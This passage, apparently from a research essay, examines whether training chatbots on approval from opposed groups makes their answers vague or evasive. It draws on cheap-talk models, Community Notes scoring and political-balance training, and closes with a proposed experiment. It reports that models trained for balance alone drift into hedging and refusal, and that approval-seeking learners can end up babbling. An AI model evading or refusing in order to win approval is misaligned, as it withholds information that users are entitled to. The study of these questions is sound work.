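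The conditions behind this result probably favor informative talk more than training on human ratings does, because the audience in the model adapts faster than the algorithm, whereas a reward model adapts more slowly than the chatbot. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a slower audience would make communication less informative and might even reduce it to babbling.

Calvano and colleagues also reward their algorithm for getting the audience to act on the state, give or take a bias. A pure approval-seeker is rewarded only for approval. If the same algorithm spoke for the governor with two towns, a message would earn her the same approval whichever town the reform favors, so the algorithm's estimates of that message's value would become equal in both cases. If learning settled, the algorithm would therefore babble, sending the same mix of messages whatever the facts, even when the governor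 needs only one town and honesty would earn her twice as much. A bonus for accuracy would prevent this. These predictions are inferences from the learning rule, which Calvano and colleagues apply only to a single audience.

### When language models listen

Cheap talk depends on listeners as well as speakers, and language models may respond to a message for reasons other than its content. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, pairs of small models played repeated games in which each chose one of two actions. In half of the matches, they first exchanged a sentence about their intentions. The models changed their action between rounds 64 percent of the time without messages and 19 percent of the time with them.

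To test whether content mattered, the researchers replaced the partner's message with irrelevant text. For Qwen 2.5, the real message steadied the next choice much more than irrelevant text presented in the same way. For Falcon 3, the real message and plain irrelevant text had about the same effect. In all four models, the effect of a cooperative or selfish message depended on what the partner had just done. The messages were about intentions and each had one listener, so the study doesn't test how a speaker handles two audiences. But it gives a reason to directly measure what readers learn from a message, because something else may have changed their behavior.

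### Notes that need approval from both sides

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, comes closest to a working system that selects texts by the approval of opposed groups. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives its basic formula, which predicts a rating by adding four parts: the general mood of raters, how generous the rater is, how helpful the note is, and how well the note's viewpoint matches the rater's. The system counts a note as helpful if the helpfulness part is at least 0.40, so approval that comes from a shared viewpoint doesn't count.

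In a simplified case, this rule is milder than a reward equal to the lowest group's approval. Suppose the two sides have viewpoints of -1 and +1, all raters are equally generous, and the general mood is 0.2. A note that both sides rate 0.7 scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and passes. A note that one side rates 0.9 and the other 0.1 averages 0.5, scores 0.3 and fails. But a note rated 1 and 0.3 scores 0.45 and passes, although one side dislikes it. The score is an average that gives both sides equal weight, however many raters each side has. The models predict much less evasion under such an average than under the lowest-group rule. The real system also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, which this example ignores.

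*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* reports a three-month field test that ended in January 2026. A system based on language models wrote 1,614 notes, and the researchers compared them with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 35.8 | 26.9 |
| Average number of links | 1.51 | 1.23 |
| Tagged "clear" by raters who found them at least somewhat helpful | 65% | 65% |
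| Tagged as citing good sources by the same raters | 58% | 51% |
| Tagged as missing key points by raters who found them at most somewhat helpful | 38% | 39% |
| Tagged as not needed by the same raters | 37% | 26% |

The AI notes therefore don't look like evasions. They cited more sources than the human notes, and raters were just as likely to call them clear. The system also avoided some hard cases by writing no note. It skipped 29 percent of the posts because it rated them unlikely to mislead anyone, and 7 percent because it found too little evidence.

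On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The test didn't compare notes that won approval from both sides with notes that didn't, so it can't show whether needing such approval makes notes more or less specific. In 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* had proposed training on ratings, but the researchers didn't train their system that way.

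### Does vague wording win over the other side?

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures a statement's ambiguity by how much raters disagree about which concrete cases it permits. If 30 raters split 15 to 15 on a case, the disagreement is 1, the maximum. If they split 27 to 3, it is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. The statement's ambiguity is the average disagreement over all the cases. By this measure, "The university affirms its commitment to truth" is likely to be vague as a rule about campus speech, although every word in it is plain.

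Dong and colleagues used language models to simulate the raters and applied the measure to four online consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. Participants wrote the statements and voted on them, and the platform sorted the voters into two opposed groups. The researchers scored each statement by the lowest-group rule, taking the lower of the two groups' approval rates. Vaguer statements did not score higher in any consultation, and in one they may have scored slightly lower.

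They also studied statements by the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts positions a small group might agree on. In a 2023 experiment, British participants discussed questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage, and rated the drafts. In groups that started out divided, fewer people strongly agreed with the vaguer statements, and more agreed slightly or were neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed.

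This counts against the illustration in which a vague answer pleases both groups because each reads its own view into it. In these discussions, vaguer statements lost their strongest supporters and won over few opponents. However, the simulated raters agreed only moderately with human ones, with a correlation of 0.48 on 20 university policies. The Habermas Machine statements in the analysis were all ones their groups had ranked first, so the sample leaves out the drafts that lost. Dong and colleagues also warn that the relationships may not be causal.

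### Training for political balance

Language models can also become evasive when their reward depends on political balance. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* measures this by giving models matching requests about opposed subjects, such as gun control and gun rights. An AI judge scores whether the two answers treat their subjects alike and, separately, whether each answer helps the user. A model that answers everything with caveats scores high for balance but low for helpfulness.

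According to the paper, training for balance alone pushes a model toward hedging and refusal. A published instruction from Anthropic for its Claude models to be even-handed had a similar effect, raising balance and lowering helpfulness at about the same rate. The researchers therefore multiply the reward's two scores instead of adding them. With the point values given earlier, a balanced and helpful answer gets 12, a slightly slanted but helpful one gets 6, and a balanced but evasive one gets 4.

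Training a small model, Qwen3-14B, with this reward raised its balance score from 21 to 62 percent and its helpfulness score from 52 to 95 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 38 and 76 percent. Balance and helpfulness can therefore improve together when the reward covers both. However, AI judges scored the answers using a rubric, and no opposed groups of people rated them.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary how much two groups of raters disagree and measure how vague a system's answers become. The existing studies cover one audience, compare systems instead of levels of disagreement, or analyze texts people had already written.

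A test could use the rent cap example with fictional cities, so that raters couldn't already know the answer. Suppose each group's approval is 0.5 when it learns nothing, and rises or falls by up to s/2 as it becomes sure its side is right or wrong. The strength of disagreement, s, ranges from 0, where neither group cares about the answer, to 1, as in the earlier rent cap example. The company adds a bonus of 0.25 for a correct answer.

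If the reward is the average of the two groups' approval, a true answer earns 0.75 and an evasive one 0.5, whatever the level of disagreement s. If the reward is the lower of the two groups' approval, a true answer earns 0.75 − s/2, so the evasive answer earns more once s exceeds 0.5. The table applies Shapira and colleagues' training formula, with a strength of 10, to a chatbot that is initially equally likely to give a true or an evasive answer.

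| Strength of disagreement | Reward for the truth, lowest group | Reward for evasion | True answers after training, lowest group | True answers after training, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 78% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 22% | 92% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 8% | 92% |

Researchers could start without training a model. They could have a chatbot write 20 answers to each question, then pick the one with the highest reward under each rule. Simulated raters who follow the formula would show whether the setup works, and human raters would then show whether people reward evasion. The results on the Habermas Machine give reason to doubt that they do.

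To measure vagueness, the researchers would show the chosen answers to new readers from both groups and ask each reader how likely it is that the cap reduced the number of homes. If readers still think the chances are even, the answer was uninformative. If they become confident of the wrong answer, it misled them. If both groups become more confident that their own side is right, the answer works like Humphrey's slogan. An average over all readers would hide this last pattern, because the two groups' errors would cancel out.

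The researchers should also check their results against the wording of the answers. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had planned in advance how their program would decode messages, but it misread answers that named a range. GPT-5.5 had divided the scale into seven ranges almost exactly as the theory predicts, but the program counted only two. The team discovered the error by reading the messages.
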